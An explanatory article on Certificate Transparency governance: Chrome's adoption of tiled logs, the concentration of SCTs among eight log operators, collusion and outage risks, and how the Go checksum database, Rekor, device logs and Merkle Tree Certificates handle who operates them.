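Chrome has used the move to tiles to tighten its deadline. It first planned an MMD of 10 seconds (DeBlasio, 2024, *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*). Adit Sachde objected that this would be wasteful for quiet logs. A log that receives 15 certificates per second has only 150 after 10 seconds, so it must publish a partial tile. Monitors download that tile and then the full one, which by his estimate doubles the number of requests and adds 50% to the traffic. He suggested 60 seconds, which is about how often monitors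 check a log.

DeBlasio liked a short MMD because it limits how many certificates can go missing if a log suddenly stops publishing. If Sachde's log signs SCTs before publishing, it can have at most 900 signed but unpublished certificates under a one-minute MMD, compared with about 1.3 million under a 24-hour one. Chrome settled on a one-minute MMD in February 2025.

From version 134, released in March 2025, Chrome counted SCTs from the new tiled logs, but it still required every certificate to have at least one SCT from an RFC 6962 log. Operators could submit tiled logs for inclusion from 1 April, and Chrome asked those who already ran older logs to keep running them. Adoption was slow at first, and only one operator had submitted tiled logs when DeBlasio called for 2027 shards. He asked the others to offer RFC 6962 shards for at least the first half of 2027.

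By November 2025 Chrome recognised tiled logs from three operators. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement for an older log. Because of Chrome's update cycle, the change could not take full effect before mid-March 2026. Chrome has probably dropped the requirement, since its certificate policy no longer contained it in June 2026, although Chromium's code still had a switch for enforcing it.

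Let's Encrypt moved faster than the others. Aas (2025) announced that its RFC 6962 logs would stop accepting certificates on 30 November 2025 and go offline on 28 February 2026. He had postponed both dates so that browsers would fully trust the organisation's tiled logs first. In March 2026, Chrome was still asking existing operators, in its log policy, to maintain their older logs.

Chrome promised to accept new logs using the older RFC 6962 interface until at least the end of 2026 and has set no date for ending support. Ayer noted that three operators had put caches of tiles in front of their databases, and in May 2026 the proposal *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* suggested a standard way to do this.

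### Two operators, one program

Chrome's requirement for an older log guarded against a risk that its two-operator rule does not cover. Two independent companies can still run the same software. If a bug makes both their logs sign inconsistent trees, Chrome may have to retire both, and a certificate whose only two SCTs come from these logs stops working. A security hole could be worse, since an attacker might use it to take over both logs. Hardenize had warned of this when most logs ran the same older codebase.

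Within days of Sunlight's announcement in March 2024, its logs were found to share a bug. Ayer's monitor detected that at least 10 of the 15 public Sunlight logs had signed an empty tree with a root hash of all zeros, when RFC 6962 requires the hash of an empty string. Valsorda had reused code from the Go Checksum Database, another transparency log, which defines the empty tree differently. McPherrin confirmed that the bug affected every Sunlight log, because they all started the same way. These were test logs, so no websites were affected, but any log meant for browsers needed a new key.

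Operators now have more programs to choose from. transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* lists Sunlight, Cloudflare's Azul, Itko and CompactLog alongside TesseraCT, and argues that having several makes CT more resilient. That is true only if operators use different ones. The three operators whose tiled logs Chrome recognised in November 2025 used only two programs between them. IPng Networks runs half of its logs on Sunlight and half on TesseraCT, so a bug in one program should affect only half of them.

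Storage raises the same problem. Laurie predicted that moving the hard work into cloud storage could lead to simultaneous outages of many logs. McPherrin conceded the point and added that the logs of Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and TrustAsia all appeared to run on Amazon's cloud already. An outage of Amazon's S3 storage service like the one in 2017 could stop every tiled log that uses it. Software that fails safely would at least keep those logs from damaging their records. Sunlight can also run without a cloud provider. Valsorda (2025), in *Sunlight v0.4.0, including a Static CT API client*, added support for storing a log on local disks, which the Tuscolo logs use.

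Chrome leaves the choice of software to operators. Even the old requirement did not guarantee that a certificate's SCTs came from two different programs, because an operator could put an RFC 6962 interface in front of a tiled log and submit it to Chrome as an older log. Without the requirement, a certificate can satisfy Chrome with two SCTs from Sunlight logs, as long as different organisations run the logs.

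## How few operators does the system depend on, and why?

Acer thanked eight log operators in his October 2025 slides: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. A CA needs receipts from at least two of them for its certificates to work in the major browsers. Treitz and Künnemann counted seven recognised operators for Chrome and Firefox and eight for Safari, because IPng Networks was on only some log lists.

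There are many more logs than operators, so the number of logs is a poor guide to how many organisations run them. Korzhitskii and Carlsson surveyed 57 logs in October 2019. By their table, Google recognised 37 of these, run by only five operators: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. Google and DigiCert together ran 26. Let's Encrypt had qualified the day before the survey, so until then all the logs Google recognised were run by four organisations.

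Sharding further inflates the number of logs. Geomys' *Tuscolo CT log* (2026) listed five Tuscolo logs on 1 November 2026. Geomys, a company of open-source maintainers, had launched Tuscolo on a single server, where one hardware fault could take every shard offline.

### A concentration index

CAs also use the operators unevenly, which the number of operators doesn't show. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) monitored internet traffic leaving the University of California at Berkeley for 13 months up to May 2018. They saw 26.5 billion encrypted connections, about a third of them with SCTs. Three logs, two of them Google's, supplied 64% of the SCTs they saw embedded in certificates.

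The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each operator's percentage of all SCTs. The index is 10,000 if one operator issues all SCTs and 1,250 if eight operators issue equal shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal operators that would be just as concentrated.

A comparable figure for 2026 has to be estimated from two sources. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) uses data from the scanning company Censys to show which logs the large CAs rely on. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the dashboard, and Valsorda had not read its code. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) ranks CAs by certificates issued in the four weeks to 19 June. Its total of 4.55 billion certificates looks far too high, so only the proportions are useful here. The largest share, Let's Encrypt's, is at least plausible,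 because Let's Encrypt said in 2025 that it issued a majority of all publicly trusted certificates.

| CA | Share of certificates | Assumed source of its SCTs |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 54.5% | Half from tiled logs (Geomys, IPng, Let's Encrypt), half from RFC 6962 logs (Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Sectigo, TrustAsia) |
| Google Trust Services | 13.5% | The same five RFC 6962 operators |
| Sectigo | 11.2% | Google and Sectigo |
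| GoDaddy | 4.8% | Cloudflare, DigiCert and Google |
| DigiCert | 3.5% | DigiCert and Google |
| All others | 12.5% | DigiCert, Google and Sectigo |

The calculation assumes that each certificate has two SCTs and that each CA divides its SCTs equally among the operators in its group. Valsorda reported that Let's Encrypt spreads its load evenly and has preferred tiled logs since 27 March 2026. Rob Stradling said in the same thread that in April 2026 Apple still required one SCT from an RFC 6962 log, so Let's Encrypt presumably can't use tiled logs exclusively.

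Google's share, for example, is 27.25/5 + 13.5/5 + 11.2/2 + 4.8/3 + 3.5/2 + 12.5/3, or 21.3%. Here are the results beside the shares measured at Berkeley:

| Operator | 2017–18, % of SCTs | Squared | 2026 estimate, % of SCTs | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 57.97 | 3,361 | 21.3 | 454 |
| Symantec | 22.11 | 489 | | |
| DigiCert | 13.78 | 190 | 15.7 | 246 |
| Venafi | 5.58 | 31 | | |
| Sectigo, formerly Comodo | 0.45 | 0 | 17.9 | 320 |
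| Cloudflare | 0.07 | 0 | 9.8 | 96 |
| Certly | 0.01 | 0 | | |
| Geomys | | | 9.1 | 83 |
| IPng Networks | | | 9.1 | 83 |
| Let's Encrypt | | | 9.1 | 83 |
| TrustAsia | | | 8.2 | 67 |
| **Index** | | **4,071** | | **1,432** |

By this measure, CT went from the equivalent of about two and a half equal-sized operators to about seven. The first figure overstates the number of operators, because DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business in October 2017, during the measurement period. Counting the two companies as one operator raises the index to 4,680.

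The two columns also measure different things. The Berkeley figures count every visit, so popular sites weigh more, while the 2026 figures count each certificate once. Scheitle and colleagues also scanned the web in May 2018 and, counting certificates, found SCTs from Cloudflare's Nimbus2018 log in 74% of those with embedded SCTs, from Google's Icarus in 71%, from Google's Rocketeer in 19% and from Comodo's Sabre in 13%. If these four logs had been the only ones, the index would have been about 4,400. The index has therefore fallen since then, even though the 2026 figure is rough. The 2026 index would barely change, to 1,526, if Let's Encrypt took both of its SCTs from tiled logs.

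Most of the improvement comes from one CA, Let's Encrypt. Without its certificates, Google has 35% of the SCTs, Sectigo 27% and DigiCert 22%, and the index rises to about 2,590, equivalent to fewer than four operators of equal size. Valsorda found that Let's Encrypt was apparently the only CA spreading its load evenly over the usable logs. A change to Let's Encrypt's configuration could undo much of the improvement in a day.

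Valsorda warned against the easier method of comparing how fast logs grow, because anyone can copy certificates from one log to another. Tuscolo, for example, gained 1.9 million entries on 7 June 2026 and 14.5 million on 1 November, but the totals do not show how much of the increase came from CAs that wanted SCTs and how much from copying. Similarly, Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* shows that the log held 1.5 billion of the 2.8 billion certificates eligible for it.

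### The one-Google-log rule

Google's 58% share in the Berkeley data resulted largely from Chrome's own policy. Chrome required at least one SCT from a Google log and one from another operator's log, starting in 2015 for extended-validation certificates (which have the strictest identity checks) and in 2018 for all others. A certificate with two SCTs therefore always had one from Google. A 50% share alone adds 2,500 to the index, however many other operators there are.

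Ristić explained that the rule was meant to stop two operators from colluding to hide an attacker's certificate. Such a certificate would carry all the right SCTs, and a browser maker's test submissions would not expose the operators. While every certificate needed a Google SCT, nobody could hide one this way without Google's log, and Google trusted its own log. However, an outage at Google could hold up every CA.

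Once Chrome had SCT auditing, it stopped requiring an SCT from a Google log for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. Ristić wrote that this removed Google's logs as a single point of failure "at least in theory", since the system still needed more operators.

Many CAs carried on as before. Four years later, Valsorda found that Sectigo, GoDaddy and DigiCert all still used Google's logs, which Seo Suchan attributed to the old rule. Freddy Zhang of Google Trust Services confirmed that its submission software had not been updated to reflect the end of the rule and did not yet support tiled logs. He expected this to change in the second half of 2026. Stradling explained that Sectigo used a fixed list of logs and usually edited it only when a log was down or having problems. He was building a program to pick suitable logs automatically, and hoped other CAs would use it too.

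### Operators with other roles

Chrome's two-operator rule requires the operators to be independent of each other. It does not require them to be independent of the CA, the browser maker or the companies that host the logs, and most of the eight have at least one of these other roles:

| Operator | CA | Browser maker | Large cloud or delivery network | Log software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Applied in 2026 | | Yes | Azul |
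| DigiCert | Yes | | | Its own, for Yeti and Nessie |
| Geomys | | | | Sunlight |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trillian, TesseraCT |
| IPng Networks | | | | |
| Let's Encrypt | Yes | | | Supported Sunlight's development |
| Sectigo | Yes | | | A cache for log downloads |
| TrustAsia | Yes | | | |

Five of the eight operators are CAs, the organisations that CT is meant to monitor. Sectigo and DigiCert each get their SCTs from Google's logs and their own. If Sectigo issued a rogue certificate and hid it in its own log, Google's log would be the only remaining safeguard in a typical certificate. The certificate would still satisfy Chrome's rule, because Sectigo and Google are different operators.

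Cloudflare, which already operates logs, plans to become a certificate authority (CA) too, as it announced on 29 September in *Building a certificate authority for the whole Internet* (2026). It wants to reduce the web's dependence on a few dominant CAs. According to its press release, it has applied to the root programmes of Chrome, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, and has agreed to buy an established root key from GlobalSign so that old devices will accept its certificates. If browsers admit it, the web will have one more large CA, and Geomys and IPng Networks will be the only log operators that do not issue certificates. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare also intends to issue Merkle Tree Certificates, a new type with transparency built in, from early 2027.

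Operators also depend on one another's services. In July 2025 Stradling wrote in *Improving Sectigo's RFC6962 logs and introducing CF_CTile* that Sectigo's logs now ran behind Cloudflare's network. In December 2025 the Chinese CA SHECA stopped using logs that were not yet Usable. Its representative Alvin Wang said in the thread *Ongoing CT Logging Mistakes by CAs* that three remained: Cloudflare's Nimbus2027 and Sectigo's Tiger2027h1 and Elephant2027h1. Two operators run these logs, but an outage of Cloudflare's network could make all three unreachable and leave SHECA unable to issue certificates that browsers accept.

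Let's Encrypt started its Oak log in 2019 with a year's funding from Sectigo, a rival log operator, according to The Register's *We like transparency and we're a CA, hackers hack all night* (2019). Sectigo said its sponsorship made the log economically possible. Both were among the five operators that Korzhitskii and Carlsson counted that October. Nothing suggests that Sectigo influenced how Let's Encrypt ran Oak, but the two were less independent than they would appear on a log list.

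Google has the most roles in the system. It makes Chrome, compiles the log list that Firefox and Edge also rely on, issues certificates, runs logs and operates the only SCT auditor. Treitz and Künnemann concluded that Google essentially decides which logs are trusted, even for other browsers. A server sends its certificate before it knows which browser is asking, so site owners need SCTs that work in Chrome and gain nothing from adding logs that Chrome does not recognise. Apple keeps a separate list, which qualifies this conclusion.

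### What dishonest operators could hide

The formal analysis by Treitz and Künnemann shows how much depends on these organisations being honest. Suppose an attacker controls a CA and gets a rogue certificate for example.com, with one SCT each from logs A and B.

If A is corrupt and B is honest, the certificate still appears in B, but Treitz and Künnemann point out that transparency then holds only for B. A monitor has to read B to see the certificate, and since it cannot know which log is honest, it has to read them all. Some monitors do not read every log. Merklemap has announced that it will not support tiled logs, so if B were a tiled log, Merklemap would miss the certificate unless somebody copied it to an older log.

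If both logs are corrupt, they can hide the certificate by omitting it, or by showing the victim a tree that includes it and showing monitors a tree that does not. The second method would work even against a browser that asked for an inclusion proof, because the proof would be valid for the tree the victim sees. In either case, monitors have no evidence of the certificate unless it is one of the few that Chrome reports through SCT auditing.

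Chrome accepts an SCT from a small operator such as Geomys just as it accepts one from Google, so an attacker needs any two of the eight operators and will choose the two that are easiest to corrupt. By Treitz and Künnemann's formula, if a certificate needs SCTs from *n* operators and browsers recognise *N*, then at least *N* − (*n* − 1) operators must be honest or at least not colluding. When two SCTs are required, that means seven of eight operators, or nineteen of twenty.

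A larger pool of operators makes the system more resistant to outages but gives an attacker more pairs to choose from. Eight operators form 28 possible pairs. Under the old Google rule, an attacker needed one of the seven pairs that include Google. In 25 of the 28 pairs, at least one operator is also a CA, so the two organisations could issue a rogue certificate and hide it without anyone else's help. If Cloudflare becomes a CA, the number will rise to 27. An organisation's CA and its logs may have separate staff and keys, in which case an attacker would have to compromise both, but the two-operator rule does not require this separation.

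Raising *n* would remedy this. If certificates needed SCTs from three operators, six honest operators out of eight would be enough. But certificates would be larger, every log would carry more load, and a CA would need three working operators whenever it issued a certificate.

Treitz and Künnemann also examined gossip, an abandoned proposal for browsers to share the signed tree heads they receive with monitors. They proved that a monitor could then catch a log that shows different trees to different people, but could not determine whether the hidden certificate was rogue, because a tree head does not contain the certificate. SCT auditing avoids this problem because the browser sends the certificate itself, but it requires trust in Google's auditor, which could ignore a rogue certificate. They modelled a version, which no browser uses, in which the auditor gives the browser a signed receipt.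 If a domain owner later discovered the rogue certificate, the receipt would prove that the auditor had received it.

### Losing the largest operators

If Google lost all its logs tomorrow, no compliant certificate would stop working immediately, because each one also has an SCT from another operator. The danger lies in losing two large operators together. Using the assumptions behind the 2026 index, the worst pair is Google and Sectigo. Certificates with SCTs only from these two would fail:

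- all of those issued by Sectigo, 11.2% of the total;
- a third of those from the smaller CAs, 4.2%;
- a tenth of those from Google Trust Services, 1.4%, since its five operators form ten pairs.

That adds up to about 17%. Let's Encrypt's certificates would survive because each has an SCT from a tiled log, and neither Google nor Sectigo supplies SCTs from tiled logs in this estimate. The 17% is a rough figure because the calculation counts new certificates rather than all those in use and ignores any third SCT.

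CAs would also have to get new SCTs from the remaining logs, which might not be able to handle the extra load. Scheitle and colleagues report that Let's Encrypt began logging more than two million precertificates a day in March 2018. Apart from Google's logs, Cloudflare's Nimbus carried most of this load, and it developed performance problems that led to a discussion about disqualifying it. The researchers had already urged CAs to spread their submissions more evenly.

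A particular certificate can also have fewer operators available than are on the list. In November 2025, for example, only Sectigo had 2027 shards that were Usable at Apple.

Concentration makes the logs harder to use even when none of them fails. Mozilla's CRLite tells Firefox which certificates their CAs have revoked. John Schanck replied to Valsorda that CRLite finds those certificates by reading the logs, and that it was struggling to keep up with DigiCert's Wyvern and Sphinx, Google's Xenon and two TrustAsia logs. If a certificate had SCTs only from these logs, CRLite covered it late or not at all.

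### Why so few organisations run logs

Until recently, cost was one reason there were so few operators. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, wrote that the yearly cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs was "approaching seven figures" and that such costs had greatly limited the number of organisations willing to run a log. Most of the money went on databases. Each shard took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and serving downloads required large machines with fast disks and a lot of memory. Let's Encrypt also kept a second copy of the data in Amazon's S3 storage to reduce the load on the databases.

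Merklemap disputes the figure. It calculates that 20 terabytes cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's list price of $0.115 per gigabyte per month, and that the total should not exceed $200,000 even with large machines and several copies. The storage figure is correct, but Aas had not said that storing a single copy was expensive, and Merklemap's allowance for the other costs is a guess. Aas did not publish an itemised bill either. Even Merklemap's upper figure is a lot for a volunteer or a small non-profit.

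Tiled logs cost far less. Valsorda (2025), in *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, put the annual cost to Geomys at £7,760 ($10,350), about a hundredth of what Let's Encrypt was paying. The total consists of roughly £500 a month plus £5,250 of hardware spread over three years. Valsorda (2026) reported in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* that a year later the logs still needed only two processor cores, 300 megabytes of memory and 260 gigabytes of disk space. By November the entries took up 1.2 terabytes, so storage requirements can grow quickly. Let's Encrypt expected its own tiled logs to cost more than Tuscolo but much less than Oak.

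Geomys and IPng Networks both joined after browsers began accepting tiled logs, which suggests that cost had kept small organisations out. Geomys itself pays for Tuscolo, which it describes as public infrastructure. Its partner Port 179, a small company that runs the network-information site bgp.tools, hosts the server. It is unclear how IPng Networks pays for its logs.

Cheaper software reduces the cost of running a log but gives no one a reason to pay it. Neither browser programme pays its operators, and RFC 6962 forbids operators to put conditions on access to the data. The logs benefit everyone who uses the web. CAs do have a reason to pay, because they cannot sell working certificates without SCTs, and this probably explains why five of the eight operators are CAs. Let's Encrypt asks readers of its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* to sponsor the work or donate.

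Running a log is also round-the-clock work. According to Acer's slides, operators should provide 99% availability, 100% correctness and "101% Communication", which means incident reports and notice of maintenance and downtime. Tuscolo's operator has to meet the same standard as Google, but has so few people that when one person's phone battery died, a colleague had to handle the August slowdown alone.

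Unlike a CA, a log operator does not need a formal audit, because outsiders can check its work. But Let's Encrypt says browser makers generally prefer stable organisations with experience running public internet services. This preference is sensible because nobody can replace a log's key, but it favours the kind of company already on the list.

Several operators have left. Of the seven in the Berkeley data, Certly, Symantec and Venafi no longer run recognised logs. Venafi's second log gained recognition, but Korzhitskii and Carlsson list it as read-only by late 2019. Izenpe, StartCom, WoSign and CNNIC are not among the eight either. TrustAsia is the only operator to have come back and stayed after Chrome removed all its logs.

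Let's Encrypt chose to close Oak. Aas cited the cost and the risk of missing a merge deadline, which had led other operators to lose their logs. In early December, McPherrin (2025) announced in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that Oak would stop accepting certificates that week, now that the tiled logs Sycamore and Willow were Usable. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt confirmed that the 2026 shards would go offline after February.

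Those shards covered certificates that expired as late as January 2027, so Let's Encrypt was switching them off while some of the certificates they covered were still in use. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Let's Encrypt Willow2025h1b* lists both as Retired in Chrome. A certificate with an SCT from Oak and one from Google now depends on Google's log, just as if Chrome had disqualified Oak for a failure. The closure left only five operators with RFC 6962 logs, although the total number of operators stayed the same. As of April 2026, every certificate that had to work on Apple devices still needed an SCT from one of those five operators' RFC 6962 logs.

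In November 2025, DeBlasio expected at least one more operator to apply soon with a tiled log. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt, writing in a personal capacity, looked forward to both new operators and new software. In their 2026 count, Treitz and Künnemann still found only seven or eight operators.

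## How do other transparency logs settle who operates them?

A browser maker can drop a CT log because other operators' logs can take its place. Most other transparency logs have a single operator, often the company whose software relies on the log. These logs differ in who runs them, who checks them, who can remove the operator, and what happens if they stop.

### The Go checksum database

Google alone runs the Go checksum database, a transparency log for Go, a programming language developed at Google. Go users build programs from modules, which are packages of code that other developers publish on sites such as GitHub. The `go` command downloads these modules, but it will not normally install a public one unless its checksum, a hash of its contents, appears in the database.

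Suppose an attacker takes over a developer's GitHub account and publishes a malicious version 0.4.1 of a module. When somebody first requests it, the database fetches it and records its checksum. Everyone who installs it afterwards must get the same code, and the developer can check the log and find a version they never released.

The `go` command requests an inclusion proof from the log before it installs anything new, whereas a browser accepts an SCT. It also stores the latest tree head it has seen and checks that newer ones extend it. Because the proof comes before installation, Go's database has no equivalent of an SCT or an MMD. Eleven of the 23 failures in Ayer's tally began with a promise to log a certificate later, and Google makes no such promise to Go's users. Google can avoid making one because a developer installing a module can wait for a lookup that would slow down a web page.

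Outsiders check the database. *sourcespotter-authorize* (Ayer, 2026) describes Source Spotter, a free service from Ayer's company SSLMate that lists every version of a developer's modules that the database records. Ayer writes that "approximately 100%" of these records are legitimate, so a developer who gets an alert for each one will probably overlook an illegitimate one. His solution is a small program that signs a list of checksums for the versions the developer has released and sends it to Source Spotter. The developer's feed then shows only versions that aren't on the list. To keep version 0.4.1 out of that feed, the attacker would also have to steal the key that signs the list.

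The same monitoring would reveal a malicious version that Google itself had published. Ayer acknowledges that it could not prevent the attack, but it could give developers time to respond. Go does not automatically update a program to the newest version of each module, so most users would not have installed the malicious one yet.

Nobody outside Google can remove it as the log's operator, because Google maintains the `go` command and builds the log's address and public key into it. A user can choose another database or turn off the check, but the command accepts no second public database by default. If the log signed two inconsistent trees, a monitor could prove it, but Google would decide how to respond.

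A second operator would make the database more resistant to outages, but it would add less protection against Google, because Google could also put malicious code into the `go` command. Source Spotter covers part of this risk by checking that the published builds of Go can be reproduced from their source code.

If the database went offline, existing projects would mostly keep working, because each project stores the checksums of the modules it already uses. The `go` command would refuse new modules and versions until the database returned or the user turned off the check.

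### Sigstore's Rekor log

Rekor, a log of software signatures, also has one public operator, but no single company controls that operator. Rekor belongs to Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Several companies, including Google and Red Hat, have contributed engineers. When a developer signs a package with Sigstore, Rekor records the signature, so developers can check for signatures that someone else has made in their name. Anyone can monitor the log, and Sigstore publishes a program for this.

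Programs that verify Sigstore signatures get Rekor's public key from a file that Sigstore distributes. Sigstore gave the root keys for this file to five people from different organisations and required three of them to approve a change. Three keyholders could therefore replace Rekor's key or hand the log to a new operator, and the programs would pick up the change from the file. Sigstore already uses the file to make planned switches to a new log with a new key, much as CT operators start new shards.

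But Rekor has no second operator already running a log that could take over immediately. If Rekor stopped, users could still verify most packages signed earlier, because a signature normally comes with evidence that it was logged, but developers couldn't sign new releases in the usual way. Sigstore has set itself a target of 99.5% availability, which allows half as much downtime as Chrome's 99%.

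### Logs run by the maker of the device

Apple runs the log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for an iPhone. It logs a hash of every software release for these servers. An iPhone sends a request only after checking proof that the server is running software in the log. To read one person's requests with a special version of the software, Apple would have to log that version or change the iPhone's check. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to examine.

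Google's log for its Pixel phones contains hashes of the phones' official system software. The phone does not consult the log when it starts. An owner who suspects somebody has installed a modified system can connect the phone to a computer, calculate the hash and ask for an inclusion proof.

In both cases the device maker writes the software, runs the log and decides which log the device or its owner should consult. Researchers can expose a false entry, but they cannot appoint another operator. If Apple's log stopped for a long time, Apple would have trouble deploying new server software, because iPhones refuse to use software that is not in the log. If the Pixel log stopped for as long, the phones would continue to work, but their owners would lose a means of checking them.

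### Merkle Tree Certificates

Browser makers are now choosing operators for a new kind of log. They want certificates that a quantum computer cannot forge, but the necessary signatures are large. A signature made with ML-DSA-44, which Chrome has chosen for mirrors, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for the signatures in today's SCTs. According to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026), simply switching algorithms could push the data exchanged at the start of a connection past 10 kilobytes and break about 5% of connections.

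Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) reduce the number of signatures by making the log part of issuance. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, proposed the design. The five authors came from Google, Cloudflare and Geomys, all of which run CT logs. Under Chrome's plans, a certificate for example.com would come about as follows:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and adds an entry to its own log.
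2. It signs a tree head that covers this entry and all the others it has added recently.
3. A mirror, run by another organisation, copies the log, checks that it is append-only and signs the tree too. Chrome calls both signatures cosignatures.
4. The CA gives example.com a standalone certificate, which contains the entry, an inclusion proof and the two cosignatures.
5. Some hours later, example.com can get a smaller certificate with no cosignatures, because up-to-date browsers have by then received the hash it leads to. Chrome calls such a reference point in the log a landmark.

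For a tree of about four million certificates, the inclusion proof takes 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, while the two cosignatures on a standalone certificate take 4,840 bytes.

CT's designers gave up on putting inclusion proofs in certificates because of the delay, but with Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs) the CA decides the order of entries in its own log. A certificate that carries an inclusion proof cannot be missing from the tree it refers to, so MTCs eliminate the case where a log issues an SCT but fails to add the certificate.

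Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) goes too far in calling it impossible to issue an MTC without including it in a public tree, because a CA can sign a tree that it never publishes. The mirror is there to prevent this, so a CA that wants to hide a certificate needs one dishonest mirror. In *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, DeBlasio (2026) expects transparency similar to CT's today. This is true for CAs such as Sectigo and DigiCert, which typically use their own log and one other, so that two organisations could hide a certificate today. MTCs would provide less transparency for a CA that now gets both its SCTs from other organisations, since hiding one of its certificates currently takes three.

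Chrome had considered other arrangements. DeBlasio's slides on transparency.dev listed four options:

- two mirrors run by third parties, as the equivalent of today's CT policy;
- one third-party mirror, with the CA's own public log counting as the other;
- a cosignature from Chrome itself, which would give the smallest certificates;
- cosignatures from mirrors run by browser makers.

The last two would have left no independent mirrors. Chrome chose the second, at least for standalone certificates. For the smaller ones, Chrome's servers check that other organisations have mirrored the log, and the browser relies on that check. Apple will require three cosignatures, according to *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026). If one comes from the CA and the others from two separate organisations, all three would have to collude to show an Apple user a certificate while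 hiding it from everyone else.

### Who gets in first

In its plan for MTCs, Chrome gives considerable weight to experience running CT logs. The first phase is a feasibility study with Cloudflare, in which an ordinary certificate backs up every MTC. In the second phase, planned for the first quarter of 2027, Chrome intends to invite CT log operators that had at least one Usable log before 1 February 2026. It wants to admit further CAs from the third quarter of that year.

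Google published the plan on 27 February 2026, too late for anyone to start a log in order to qualify. A new log needs about 100 days to become Usable, so an operator would have had to apply by late October 2025. Most or all of the eight operators on Acer's list should meet the test. Cloudflare meets it, although its applications to become an ordinary CA were still pending in September, according to Zorz. GoDaddy is a large CA but has no recognised log, so it would have to wait.

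Let's Encrypt, Google, Sectigo and DigiCert all run CT logs and together issue about 83% of certificates, according to the rough market shares used to estimate SCT concentration. A seemingly restrictive rule therefore covers most of the market from the start, but it also gives the largest issuers about two quarters' head start over smaller competitors.

Google's reason for the rule is that log operators "have already demonstrated the operational excellence" the new system needs. But the rule requires only that an operator had a Usable log, regardless of how its logs performed. DigiCert qualifies despite losing four logs in 2025, because it had newer shards that were Usable by December. An operator with no failures would not qualify if its first log became Usable on 2 February 2026.

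Running a log well is also weak evidence of how carefully an organisation checks who controls a domain, which is a CA's main job. To address this, Google is exploring having CAs publish their evidence of domain control so that anybody could verify it. Organisations that wanted to become CAs could first build a record by running mirrors and checking this evidence. Google would also like continuous outside monitoring, of the kind log operators already face, to do the job of annual audits.

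Chrome's testing programme is open to more organisations than its second phase. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, opened it to any organisation with a CA or a CT log that Chrome already recognises. TrustAsia applied in the summer, and Geomys followed on 31 July. Chrome will not accept the participants' test keys in production, a precaution that would have saved Izenpe's log in 2016, when its test and production logs shared a key.

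Participants must also run a mirror that every other CA can use. In April, DeBlasio explained that a similar expectation will apply in production because Chrome has struggled for years to secure enough logging capacity, as organisations have few incentives to run a CT log. CAs will therefore have to provide mirrors for one another, at least initially, although others may run them too. This settles who pays for the mirrors, since CAs earn money or donations from issuing certificates. But most mirrors will probably belong to CAs, so the organisations that could expose a CA's rogue certificate will mainly be its competitors. They have a commercial reason to expose it, though they may also have reasons not to because they belong to the same small industry.

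### When a CA's log stops

In CT, a CA whose usual log fails can get SCTs from another log. With MTCs, a CA cannot issue certificates while its own log is down. The site owner has to find another CA, and may have little time to do it.

*Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) explains that Chrome's draft policy allows MTCs to last up to 47 days but expects a CA's main signing key to issue only seven-day certificates. Apple has announced a limit of seven days. Ristić calculates that a site renewing its certificate after four days has three days to fix any problem. When DigiCert closed Yeti2025 to submissions for about three days in spring 2025, CAs could use other logs. If a CA's own log were unavailable for that long, sites due to renew when the outage began would have little or no time left before their certificates expired.

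The conditions for the test phase suggest that Chrome has this risk in mind. Logs and mirrors should be available 99% of the time over 30 days, and should not fall below 99.9% on more than three days in a row. A log with two minutes of downtime every day would meet the first standard but fail the second, because 99.9% availability allows only about 86 seconds of downtime a day. Most of a mirror's signed tree heads must also be within a few minutes of the CA's latest. During the test phase, a failure leads only to a notification.

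Mirrors preserve the evidence for a limited time if a CA's log disappears. Chrome expects entries to remain available for at least 14 days after a certificate expires. An entry for a seven-day certificate could therefore disappear three weeks after the CA issued it, so monitors will have to keep their own copies for later investigations.

According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, interoperability tests between different organisations' MTC software are under way. Google expects CAs to offer MTCs very early in 2027 and says most other major browsers have announced support.

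### Removable or only watched

| Log | Who runs it | Who checks it | Who can remove the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT logs | Eight organisations | Browser makers and independent monitors | Google and Apple, each for its own list |
| Go checksum database | Google | Monitors such as Source Spotter | Only Google |
| Rekor | Sigstore | Anyone who monitors it | Sigstore's keyholders |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | iPhones and outside researchers | Only Apple |
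| Pixel | Google | Owners and outside researchers | Only Google |
| MTC issuance logs | Each CA | Mirrors, monitors and Chrome | Browser makers |
| MTC mirrors | At first, mainly CAs | Monitors and Chrome | Browser makers |

Outsiders can monitor the operators of the Go, Apple and Pixel logs but cannot remove them. If they catch an operator cheating, they can publish the proof and stop using the product, but they cannot make the remaining users' software reject the log. Rekor's operator can in principle be removed, but the keyholders would first have to find a successor.

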